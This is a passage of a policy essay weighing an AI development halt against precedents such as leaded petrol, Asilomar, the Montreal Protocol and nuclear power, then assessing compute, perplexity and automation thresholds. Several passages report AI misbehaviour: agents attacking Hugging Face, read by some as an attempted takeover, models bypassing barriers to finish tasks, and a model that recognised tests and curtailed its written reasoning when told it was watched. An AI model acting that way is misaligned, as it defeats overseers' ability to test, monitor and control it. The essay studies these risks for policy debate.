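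By 1995 the United States had about 34 million mobile phone subscribers, and no large study could yet confirm or refute Reynard's accusation. The sensible response was research and a limit on how much energy a phone could send into the head. A halt to sales until scientists knew the long-term risk would have lasted decades, since COSMOS needed participants who had used phones for over 15 years. Existing customers could have supplied much of that evidence while everyone else waited, just as supporters of an AI halt want researchers to study existing models. But the fishermen in Kerala and the first users of M-Pesa would have been among those waiting, because of a risk that probably doesn't exist.

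The case for stopping in 2007, when Apple introduced the iPhone, looks stronger, but only in hindsight. The iPhone differed clearly from earlier phones, although IBM had sold a touch-screen phone with email in the 1990s. The features that now worry parents mostly came later, as companies added app stores, front cameras and feeds designed to hold attention. In 2007 people had ample evidence for banning handheld calls while driving and a weak case for continuing to monitor cancer. They had almost no evidence about how smartphones affected teenagers, because teenagers didn't have them yet, so an official who halted the iPhone that year would have been guessing.

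The exercise supports the claim that there was no point at which halting mobile phones would have been justified, but not the broader conclusion that early warnings are useless. Some narrower measure was justified at each of these dates. Measures against using a phone while driving could have started much earlier, because legislators could identify that use as dangerous even though they couldn't identify any phone as dangerous in itself.

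### How far phones resemble AI

Narrow rules worked for phones partly because regulators could correct a mistake after people had bought the product. French inspectors test phones from ordinary shops, and The Defender reports that by August 2026 they had found 65 models over the legal limit, which manufacturers withdrew or fixed with a software update. In 2023 France temporarily banned the iPhone 12. Developers can likewise withdraw or retrain an AI model while it stays on computers they control. They can't recall a model whose files anyone can download, and they could not correct a system that had escaped human control, which is the case supporters of a halt have in mind.

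The time between use and visible harm also differs. A phone can contribute to a crash within seconds, while a cancer might take decades to appear, and the COSMOS results came 31 years after Reynard's interview. Some harms from AI have appeared very quickly. OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents in about a week. AI may be easier to regulate than phones in this respect, provided that small failures come before large ones. If a capable system behaved well until it had power, there would be no small failures to warn regulators, and the history of mobile phones has no comparable case.

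People who distrusted phones could also refuse them. Amish communities in the United States keep phones in sheds outside the home, and some have tried allowing mobiles only in buggies, as Prospect's *The Amish approach to AI* (2024) describes. Elders discuss how a device would affect family and community life before deciding whether to allow it. Refusing a phone became harder as banks, employers and schools began to assume that everyone had one, and it never protected pedestrians from drivers who were on the phone. The Amish approach can protect a way of life, but a community that refused every chatbot could still depend on a power grid that somebody else's agents could attack, and it would be no safer from a worldwide loss of control over AI.

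Phones and AI differ most in the size of the worst case. Suppose that Interphone's 40% increase in glioma had been real and applied to every adult, not just the heaviest users. COSMOS recorded about 8 gliomas a year per 100,000 participants, so phones would have added about 3. In a country with 50 million adults, that would mean some 1,600 extra cases a year. This would be serious, but doctors could count the cases and governments could reduce them by changing the phones. The feared outcome for AI is the death or permanent disempowerment of everyone. The history of phones can therefore help to estimate *p* in the inequality *p* × *L* > *C*, and the FCC's delay gives some idea of *C*, but that history has almost no bearing on *L*.

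The phone record isn't a very good guide to *p* either. The cancer warning proved weak because it began with a single case and had no known mechanism, and no matching rise in cases appeared in the cancer registers. The warning about driving had support from an experiment and an obvious mechanism. The warning about AI falls between the two. Models have already bypassed barriers to complete a task, which gives the mechanism some support, but nobody has observed an AI system trying to take lasting power from people.

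Finally, phone makers did not lead the warnings about phones. CTIA, the American wireless industry's trade association, told Fox News in January 2026 that no credible evidence linked wireless devices to health problems, and on cancer the evidence mostly supports that claim. By contrast, the heads of the leading AI companies say their own product could be catastrophic. Commercial self-interest may explain some of this, but it does not explain well why Evan Hubinger admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, since a company would be unlikely to advertise that.

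## How other technologies fared when people warned against them or stopped them

Mobile phones are one case, and it is easy to find others that suggest a different lesson. Supporters of a halt can point to the treaty that protects the ozone layer, and opponents can point to the doctor who thought radio dramas were making children ill. It is fairer to look at many warnings together, and then at the few times people stopped a technology.

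### How often early warnings were right

The European Environment Agency has published two collections of case histories about warnings that governments mostly heeded too late. The first, from 2001, has 14 cases, including hazards that officials ignored despite clear evidence, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. The second, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), has 20 cases by the research institute IISD's count (2013), including lead in petrol and the mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan.

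The editors chose most of these cases because somebody had failed to act, so the cases can't show how often warnings are right, just as a study of only plane crashes can't show how often planes crash. While preparing the first volume, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable.

Hansen and Tickner tried to fill this gap in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume. They collected 88 cases that other writers had called false alarms and checked each one against scientific reviews, starting with those of international bodies such as the World Health Organization. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on the warning and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the risk did not exist. Only four of the 88 cases met both conditions.

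| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without government action | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only some of the harms | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The share of false alarms depends heavily on what counts as one. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was false and led some parents to refuse the vaccine, but it isn't counted here because no government restricted the vaccine. If all 11 alarms without government action were added, and every unsettled case later proved harmless, false alarms would make up 47 of the 88 cases, or 53%, instead of less than 5%. That is an upper limit, because the 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured women.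 Later research has weakened some of the unsettled warnings and strengthened others. It has made a link between phones and brain cancer less likely, but in 2023 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed PFOA, a chemical long used to make Teflon, as a cause of cancer.

*Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) criticised an earlier version of the review, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), for labelling very uncertain risks as real. Cox objected, for example, that it treated an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that dioxin had harmed them. He has a point, since the 28 "real" risks include the flavouring monosodium glutamate, which most food regulators consider safe. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently,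 but remain confident that few of the alleged false alarms were in fact false.

The way the review found its cases limits its result more than any single classification does. Most of the 88 cases came from a handful of writers who think governments regulate too much. The review therefore shows that these writers were often too quick to declare a danger imaginary, but not how often a new warning turns out to be right. Measuring that would require a list of warnings recorded before anyone knew the outcome.

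The four genuine false alarms also provide little evidence about halting a technology. One was a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Another was the 1976 American campaign to vaccinate everybody against swine flu, after 12 soldiers fell ill at one army base and one of them died. About 40 million people received the vaccine, which caused some deaths, and the epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making and storing the vaccine until there was a clearer sign of danger, but others thought distributing it would then take too long. People who want governments to prepare ways to slow AI down without using them yet face much the same difficulty.

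The other two did concern products. American law required a warning label on saccharin, and regulators were slow to let companies treat food with radiation. Hansen and Tickner suggest that officials can quickly notice and correct excessive regulation, but the saccharin label lasted from 1977 to 2000.

### Panics over new media

Warnings about entertainment have a much worse record. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) begins with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who studied hundreds of children in 1941 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. His work helped bring about restrictions on comics, but teenagers continued to be aggressive. Television, video games and social media later provoked similar fears.

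Orben describes a cycle with four stages. People become worried about what a new technology does to the young. Politicians gain popularity by promising to deal with it and ask scientists for answers. Scientists treat the technology as entirely new, so they repeat the early mistakes of those who studied the previous one. Before they have finished, a newer technology arrives and people worry about that instead.

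On Orben's account, people stop worrying about a technology because they have found something else to worry about, not necessarily because research has shown the old fear to be wrong. Our amusement at past panics therefore doesn't prove that they were baseless, though people often treat it as proof when they compare AI with the radio. Orben also says that somebody will eventually invent a harmful technology, and that repeated panics make society worse at recognising it.

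The successful warnings, such as those about lead and acid rain, mostly concerned a substance that scientists could measure, and scientists usually had some idea of how it did damage. Warnings about media such as radio blamed an entire technology for a vague change in all its young users, and the supporting studies, like many surveys of teenagers and their phones, could rarely separate cause from effect.

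A plausible mechanism isn't enough to prove a warning right. Saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, but through a process that doesn't appear to occur in humans. Nobody could have known this when the government required a warning label.

The fear that chatbots will make students lazy sounds a lot like the fear of comics. The fear of losing control of AI is closer to the fear of lead, since researchers can test for some of the behaviour that prompts it. But nobody can test a superintelligence that doesn't exist, so the most serious part of the warning relies on theory in a way that the warning about lead did not.

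### Leaded petrol

In February 1923 American garages began selling petrol containing tetraethyl lead, which stopped engines from knocking (burning fuel at the wrong moment). Workers who made the additive soon began to go mad and die. Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history* counts at least 19 deaths at three sites. On 5 May 1925 the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation stopped selling the product while the government considered what to do.

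The company itself decided to stop sales, because men had died and newspapers had reported the deaths. Nobody had defined a safe level of lead or any other stopping point in advance. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, pointed out that the Surgeon General could not forbid leaded petrol, or even spend public money on investigating it, without an act of Congress. The law would have covered petrol if it had been a food.

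Henderson was more worried about the public than about the factory workers. According to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, he predicted in April 1925 that lead poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed. He also observed that tetraethyl lead gives workers no warning, unlike chlorine, which rarely kills them because it hurts their eyes and throats and they run away.

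A committee of seven scientists had about seven months to investigate leaded gasoline. In *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*, Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926) found "no good grounds" at that time for a ban, as long as the government regulated the fuel. They admitted that they had studied few people for a short time. They wrote that longer use might cause chronic disease "of a less obvious character", and they asked the government to continue the research.

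Sales of leaded petrol resumed in 1926 after a halt of about a year, and within a few years nearly all American petrol contained lead. The government did not keep up the research, and the industry paid for most of it for about four decades. Critics said that other additives could have served the same purpose. According to Environmental History's *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, General Motors insisted that none could, and historians had almost no company documents to check this against until 1991.

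The United States set its first health-based limit on lead in petrol in December 1973. Bridbord and Hanson, who drafted it, stress in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009) how much they relied on scientists independent of the industry. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in 2021. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* calls the lead additive a catastrophe that damaged the intelligence of millions of children and killed millions of adults early. *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points.

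The halt inconvenienced drivers only slightly, since they went without one brand of petrol for a year. The serious mistake was ending it on the basis of a study that could not have detected the harm Henderson feared. A pause in AI could end the same way if developers spent six months confirming that their existing models behave well, when the worry is about the behaviour of far more capable ones. A halt therefore needs a test that would reveal the feared harm if it were real, and enough time to run that test.

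### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to the DNA of another. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists, including some leaders of the new field, published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone such experiments too.

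In the letter, Berg and his colleagues asked researchers not to give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and not to join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. Most other genetic research could continue. Berg's group chose what to stop by asking which experiments might create a dangerous organism that could spread, so a biologist could usually tell whether a particular experiment was covered.

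In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with safety precautions. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the better sealed the laboratory had to be, and for many experiments researchers had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside it. They still ruled out a few of the most dangerous experiments. The moratorium had lasted seven months, although American researchers waited until June 1976 for official rules from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of their work.

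The fears mostly proved exaggerated, and NIH began to relax the rules within a few years. James Watson later regretted signing the letter. Some researchers lost a year or two, but the biotechnology industry doesn't seem to have suffered much. Genentech was founded in 1976, and two years later its scientists and their partners made human insulin in bacteria. American regulators approved the insulin as a medicine in 1982.

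Asilomar is the most encouraging precedent for an AI halt, because the people who could do the work stopped voluntarily, almost everyone seems to have complied, and they resumed once they had agreed on precautions. But conditions were unusually favourable, since the researchers were few, most worked at universities and nobody was selling a product yet. NIH could also cut off funding to scientists who disobeyed. AI companies have shareholders and thousands of staff, and their funders generally want them to go faster.

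A similar stopping point would also be harder to define for AI. The 1974 letter ruled out particular experiments, but AI developers mostly use the same kind of training whether the resulting model is harmless or dangerous. The Asilomar participants deliberately left out biological weapons, and the Soviet Union later secretly applied genetic engineering to such weapons, although it had signed a treaty against them.

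### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that the gases would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them up and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Their warning described the mechanism in enough detail for other chemists to check it in the laboratory, but nobody had yet observed the damage.

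The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, because they were easy to replace there, but still allowed them in refrigerators. British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs were responsible for that loss. The protocol required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. As the evidence improved, governments tightened the target to a complete phase-out, which rich countries had almost finished by 1996. Poorer countries got extra time and money to do the same.

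The Montreal Protocol began as a slowdown and became a halt. In 1987 its negotiators agreed on a first step that industry could manage, regular scientific reviews, and a procedure for going further, so they didn't need to identify the correct stopping point then. This approach is probably the part of the protocol most worth copying for AI, and supporters of both pacing and a halt could accept it.

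A 1997 study for the Canadian government put the worldwide cost of the Montreal Protocol at about $235 billion up to 2060, against $459 billion in benefits to farming, fisheries and materials, not counting health. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cite a United Nations estimate that action on CFCs will prevent 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataracts. These figures are rough because they depend on models of a world in which nobody acted, but the benefits would have to be greatly overestimated for the treaty's costs to exceed them. The ozone layer over most of the world should recover to its 1980 level by about 2040.

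The Montreal Protocol had advantages that an AI agreement would lack. A few large chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and they could sell the replacements. Independent scientists can also measure CFCs in the air, while training an AI model leaves no comparable trace there. In 2018 scientists noticed that somebody was releasing a banned CFC, traced much of it to eastern China, and saw emissions fall soon afterwards.

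### Nuclear power

The American government expected about 1,000 nuclear reactors by the year 2000, but the country ended up with about 100, although nobody declared a moratorium. Orders began to collapse before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, from which many people date the halt. Hansen and Tickner report that by late 1975 electricity companies had deferred 122 of their 191 planned or unfinished reactors and cancelled nine more. They blame expensive borrowing and weak demand for electricity much more than fear.

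Yudkowsky and Soares instead say in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the United States "essentially destroyed" its nuclear industry with onerous regulation. Both explanations have some support. Regulators changed the rules while companies were building, which forced them to redo work and pay interest for longer. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates and colleagues, 2020) attributes over half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as supervising workers, and finds that safety rules explain only part of the growing cost of containment buildings. The two explanations are hard to separate completely because stricter rules also require more supervision.

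No reactor that an American company ordered after 1978 entered service until 2023, when the first of two new units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia opened. The pair cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. By then the country had few workers or suppliers experienced in building reactors. A long pause in AI development could last longer than intended for the same reason.

Germany is a clearer case of a government choosing to stop. In 2011 it closed eight reactors at once because of the accident at Fukushima in Japan, although it had found no new fault in its own reactors. It set a date for closing the rest, and the last shut in April 2023. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates that the early closures cost 3 to 8 billion euros a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution as power stations burned more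 coal.

With such cases in mind, Sunstein (2003) argues that a strong form of the precautionary principle (the rule that serious possible harm can justify action before proof) is useless as a guide. Every choice carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a rule against taking risks forbids everything. Halting AI development and letting it proceed both carry risks, so the sensible question is which risk is larger.

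Experts could estimate the risk from nuclear reactors only roughly. An official American study in 1975 put the chance of an accident like Three Mile Island between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 per reactor per year. With 70 reactors, about the number the United States had in 1979, that means one accident every 3.5 to 357 years. The range was this wide even though engineers had designed every part of the reactors. Estimates of the danger from AI deserve even less confidence, because AI's builders understand it much less well than engineers understood reactors.

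### Halts that began before anyone could build the product

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos, making changes they could pass on to their children. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the policies of 106 countries and found that 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy and none explicitly allowed it.

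This restraint has held fairly well, but the pressure on it is growing. In May 2025 three scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year moratorium, and later that year The Wall Street Journal reported that investors including Sam Altman had backed a company that wanted to develop the technique. The company said it would first try to show that editing embryos could be safe. The harm from waiting is hard to estimate. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one, which makes restraint easier.

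Mirror life is a more recent case and in some ways closer to AI. The molecules in living things have a left-handed or right-handed form, and a mirror bacterium would have all of them reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that such a bacterium might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants and spread without natural enemies. They thought building one would take at least ten years. Several of them had been working towards mirror cells and gave up that work.

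Scientists proposed that nobody should try to create a mirror bacterium, but that research on mirror molecules, which might make useful drugs, should continue. Researchers have since disagreed about the steps in between, such as building a mirror ribosome, the machine that cells use to make proteins. The halt has required little sacrifice so far because nobody sells mirror bacteria or depends on them. It shows that experts can agree to avoid a disaster that has never happened if they find the theory behind it convincing. AI researchers are far more divided, and many of them work for companies that depend on AI development continuing.

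### Technologies that people delayed or refused

Some researchers suspect that people exaggerate how inevitable technology is, so they have looked more systematically for cases where people restrained it. Orben cites a survey in which 53% of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that nobody can stop.

Matthijs Maas, who studies law and AI, has compiled a long list of technologies that governments or companies delayed, abandoned or never built. The United States gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft, and several countries lost interest in weapons designed to scatter radioactive dust. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. States considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

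Katja Grace has collected examples with more obvious economic value, including geoengineering, human cloning and some medical research. One shows how long a precaution can last when nobody is responsible for ending it. Group A streptococcus, the bacterium that causes strep throat and rheumatic fever, kills roughly half a million people a year. In the 1960s, a few children developed rheumatic fever after receiving an experimental vaccine against it. American regulators banned such vaccines in 1979 and did not lift the ban until 2006. There is still no vaccine on the market, and although researchers might have failed to develop one anyway, they lost decades in which they could have tried.

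Grace and Maas are both careful about what their lists prove. Grace describes the value of her examples as a guess. Maas says it is often hard to tell why a project ended. Some governments feared a technology, while others ran out of money or found that it didn't work, and giving up a weapon that nobody could have built doesn't show restraint. He also thinks his list may be too short, because a project that never got beyond a memo leaves little for historians to find. He doesn't claim that restraint would be easy for AI, or even wise.

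The usual objection, that none of these technologies was worth as much as AI to companies or armies, is partly wrong. In the early 1970s governments expected nuclear reactors to supply much of the world's electricity. Genetic engineering was clearly going to be valuable, although few people could have said how valuable. Nuclear weapons matter enormously to an army, yet most states that could build them have decided not to.

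The objection is stronger when we consider what each technology offered that the alternatives did not. A country with thousands of nuclear bombs gains very little from one gigantic bomb. Refrigerators worked well enough with other gases, and power stations could burn coal. Several states that gave up nuclear weapons had an ally that promised to defend them with its own. Today's AI models would be an adequate substitute for better ones for many purposes, but a government that believed the next model could win a war, or a company that believed the next model could automate most office work, would see no substitute.

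Maas also says that past projects were easier to abandon if they needed many years of spending before they produced anything useful, if one institution controlled them, or if the public disliked them. AI companies, however, can sell each new model within months, and several of them compete, so a halt is less likely than the length of his list might suggest. A halt is still possible because AI development depends on a few firms and their supply of chips.

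### Choosing a comparison for AI

With this many cases, almost anyone can find one that supports their view. Someone who wants a halt can compare AI with leaded petrol, where a scientist described the danger accurately and the government let sales resume. Someone who opposes a halt can choose the strep vaccine or Germany's reactors. People often choose a case that fits what they already believe, so those who think AI is dangerous see it as similar to other dangerous things.

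One way to reduce this bias is to decide which features matter before looking at how a case turned out. In judging whether a warning is right, it helps to know how well scientists understand the mechanism and how soon the harm would be visible. Scientists understand the mechanism less well for AI than for CFCs, but harm from AI would be easier to see early than harm from lead if small failures come before large ones. In judging whether people can stop, it matters more how many producers there are, what customers could use instead and whether outsiders can detect cheating. All three conditions are favorable for stopping CFCs, but only the number of producers is even fairly favorable for stopping AI.

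People often confuse whether a warning is true with whether the technology can be restrained. The treaty on CFCs worked, but that doesn't make the warning about AI any more likely to be true. Companies and governments also wouldn't be any easier to restrain if AI turned out to be as dangerous as its critics fear.

The cases show that a valuable technology can be stopped and that researchers who stop can start again later. The German figures show that precaution can be expensive. The less expensive halts left people with an adequate alternative or ended within a year or two, and the biologists of 1974 could specify exactly which experiments they meant. An AI halt that lasted for decades and covered all general-purpose models would resemble the nuclear case more than Asilomar.

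Yudkowsky and Soares dislike the restrictions on nuclear power but cite them as proof that governments can hold a technology back. That is reasonable if they also accept what the case shows about the drawbacks of doing so. Opponents of a halt often cite those drawbacks, but they should also accept that the United States built almost no new reactors for decades without becoming a police state. Computers may, however, be harder to monitor than reactors.

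## How a stopping point for AI could be chosen

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem facing anyone who wants to restrain a new technology. While the technology is new, a government can change it easily, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Mobile phones fit this description well. Restricting them in 1985 would have inconvenienced few subscribers, but officials had no way of knowing how social media would affect teenagers. Officials today have much more evidence, but restrictions would affect billions of users.

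Collingridge thought that governments were bound to make mistakes, so they should prefer decisions they could easily reverse. People who want to halt AI can use this advice, since they consider a mistaken halt easier to undo than a mistaken decision to proceed. But the long American ban on strep vaccines shows that a halt isn't always easy to undo.

Scher and colleagues expect AI to become harder to stop. Chips will spread to more places, and governments may build secret data centres once they see AI's military value. If a company trained a model that could do catastrophic damage, governments would have to control everyone who ran it, not just the few companies able to train one. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop before anyone trains such a model, which means acting before the evidence of danger is complete.

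Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event will convince everyone at once. If he is right, waiting for one is less sensible. He cited a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Three quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when two actors beside them ignored it. Yudkowsky thinks that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes leaving socially acceptable, and that AI has no equivalent. People close to a breakthrough can also badly misjudge how far away it is. Wilbur Wright thought in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and he flew two years later.

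The attack on Hugging Face partly tested this argument. It led OpenAI and Anthropic to delay some of their work, so Yudkowsky may have been too pessimistic about whether a warning would produce any response. But people still disagree about what it meant. Paul Christiano thought it unfolded much as an attempted takeover would, while Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents were acting of their own volition. If people can interpret the same event so differently, it is safer to agree on a stopping point beforehand.

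### Dates and compute limits

The simplest stopping point is a date. Lifland's proposal to pause AI research as soon as possible amounts to one. Anyone can tell whether a date has passed, and nobody has to predict what a model will be able to do. But a date is not tied to how dangerous AI has become, so it could come too early or too late. If legislators announced it well in advance, companies would have a reason to finish their largest training runs first. Officials would also need some other kind of limit to define what must stop on that day.

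A compute limit is the most developed alternative. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains four numbers, one of which is a computing speed measured in units of Nvidia's H100 chip.

| Limit | Rule |
|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Developers need approval and monitoring for any training above this amount |
| 10²³ FLOP | Nobody may use more than this amount to train an existing model further |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody may use more than this amount to train a new model |
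| 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent | Owners must keep any larger cluster in a monitored facility |

These limits support one another. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and take around a week to perform 10²² FLOP. They would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so breaking the ban with a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would be very slow.

Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses. They chose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP because they expect models below it to be safe with 2025 training methods, and because it leaves some margin for better methods. The limit is below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the limit by mid-2025.

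Treaties have set numerical limits on weapons before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and a 1922 treaty on warships required several navies to scrap ships they already had. So governments can agree on a number, but kilotons directly measure the power of a bomb, while compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

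Aguirre puts his own limit at about 10²⁵ FLOP and gives three reasons for basing it on compute. Compute has tracked the ability of general-purpose models fairly well, auditors can count it, and large amounts of it require scarce and expensive hardware. He would also limit how fast a model may run, because people can't supervise a system that works far faster than they do. A compute limit would still allow many specialised systems. For example, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, used about one 100,000th of GPT-4's training compute.

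A compute limit would block large models even if they were harmless, although Scher and colleagues would allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. It would also miss a small model that someone had found a way to make dangerous. This becomes more likely every year as researchers find ways to get the same ability from less compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed has historically fallen by a factor of three a year. At that rate, in a little over six years developers could stay within 10²⁴ FLOP and match a model that takes 10²⁷ today, which is roughly what the current leading models use. The largest cluster that inspectors could safely ignore would shrink from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three.

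For this reason Scher and colleagues would also ban research into better training methods, though they consider restricting research a bad idea in most circumstances. In an emergency, they would let the head of the treaty's technical body lower the limits immediately. The new limits would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China accepted them. This is a sensible way to keep fixed limits from becoming outdated, but it depends on two rivals agreeing quickly.

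### Capability thresholds and perplexity

A capability threshold would stop a model based on what it can do, which is closer to what people fear. Scher and colleagues would prefer this kind of limit, but they don't believe anyone can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They define superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, an ability no one could safely test.

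OpenAI thinks perplexity could help. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the case on 22 November 2026 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model reads text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Suppose a text has *N* tokens, and the model gave the token that actually came next the probability *p*₁ at the first position, *p*₂ at the second, and so on. Then

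log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*.

Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every token correctly and with certainty would score zero. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, 40% and more than 45%, respectively.

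Such small improvements have come with large changes in ability. Pachocki reports that a model scoring about 0.76 suddenly began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants companies to agree on a first limit that nobody may cross until researchers reach a specific goal, such as finding a better way to monitor models than reading their written reasoning.

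OpenAI favours perplexity partly because ordinary tests go out of date. A test that was hard for GPT-3 is useless once every model gets nearly full marks, but researchers can compare perplexity scores over many years. Developers can also forecast the score. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes how the company predicted that model's final result from training runs up to 10,000 times smaller. A company could therefore probably predict whether a planned model would cross the limit, even if it couldn't predict what the model would be able to do.

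Pachocki admits that this approach has several weaknesses. Companies train on different data and measure progress on different texts, and OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code. Nobody knows the lowest achievable score. As models approach it, smaller improvements in score will correspond to larger gains in ability, so evenly spaced limits would allow increasingly large gains from one limit to the next.

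The most serious weakness is that perplexity leaves out everything a model gains after pretraining, including the ability to reason through a problem step by step. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, although it was far more capable. A limit based on perplexity alone could miss such progress completely, and it could also stop a model that predicts text unusually well but has no dangerous abilities. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

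OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests, which would help with these problems. It hasn't proposed a number for the first limit, but based on Pachocki's argument, the obvious choice would be just above 0.70.

### Automated research and proof of safety

A government could instead stop development when AI is about to take over AI research, because after that its abilities might grow faster than people could respond. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, take this possibility seriously but regard it as uncertain. They want the United States to begin with preparations that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated.

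The automation of AI research is hard to measure because it happens gradually. A strict rule would ban ordinary programming tools, while a rule that applied only when no human was involved might take effect after the dangerous acceleration had begun. Pachocki thinks people pay too much attention to full automation. He thinks AI could conceivably speed up just one part of the work, the search for better pretraining methods, as soon as 2027. A limit on automation would stay effective longer than a limit on compute, because more efficient training wouldn't weaken it. But outsiders would find it hard to enforce, because the work happens inside companies and even METR could estimate the speed-up at Anthropic only very roughly.

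Another approach is to make developers prove that each model is safe before they go further. Nobody would have to choose a level of ability in advance, and regulators could update the tests as models changed. But this approach depends on tests that can show whether a model is safe. Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it. When they told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less. A model that behaves well under these conditions may be safe, or it may have recognised the test.

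According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A rule requiring developers to prove that their models are safe would have blocked the release. Such a rule can also be too strict, since a regulator who demanded certainty would never approve anything. Pachocki expects future models to recognise tests more often, which would make the rule work less well over time.

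This weakness is central to the dispute between Lifland and Amodei over caps on research compute. Such a cap would limit how much computing a company uses for all its research in a given period, whatever the size of its models. Officials would have to audit the company's use of chips, but would not have to decide how dangerous each model was. Lifland supports letting the government block dangerous models as well. He expects many of its decisions to be contested, but thinks this is better than relying on companies to weigh risks to the public.

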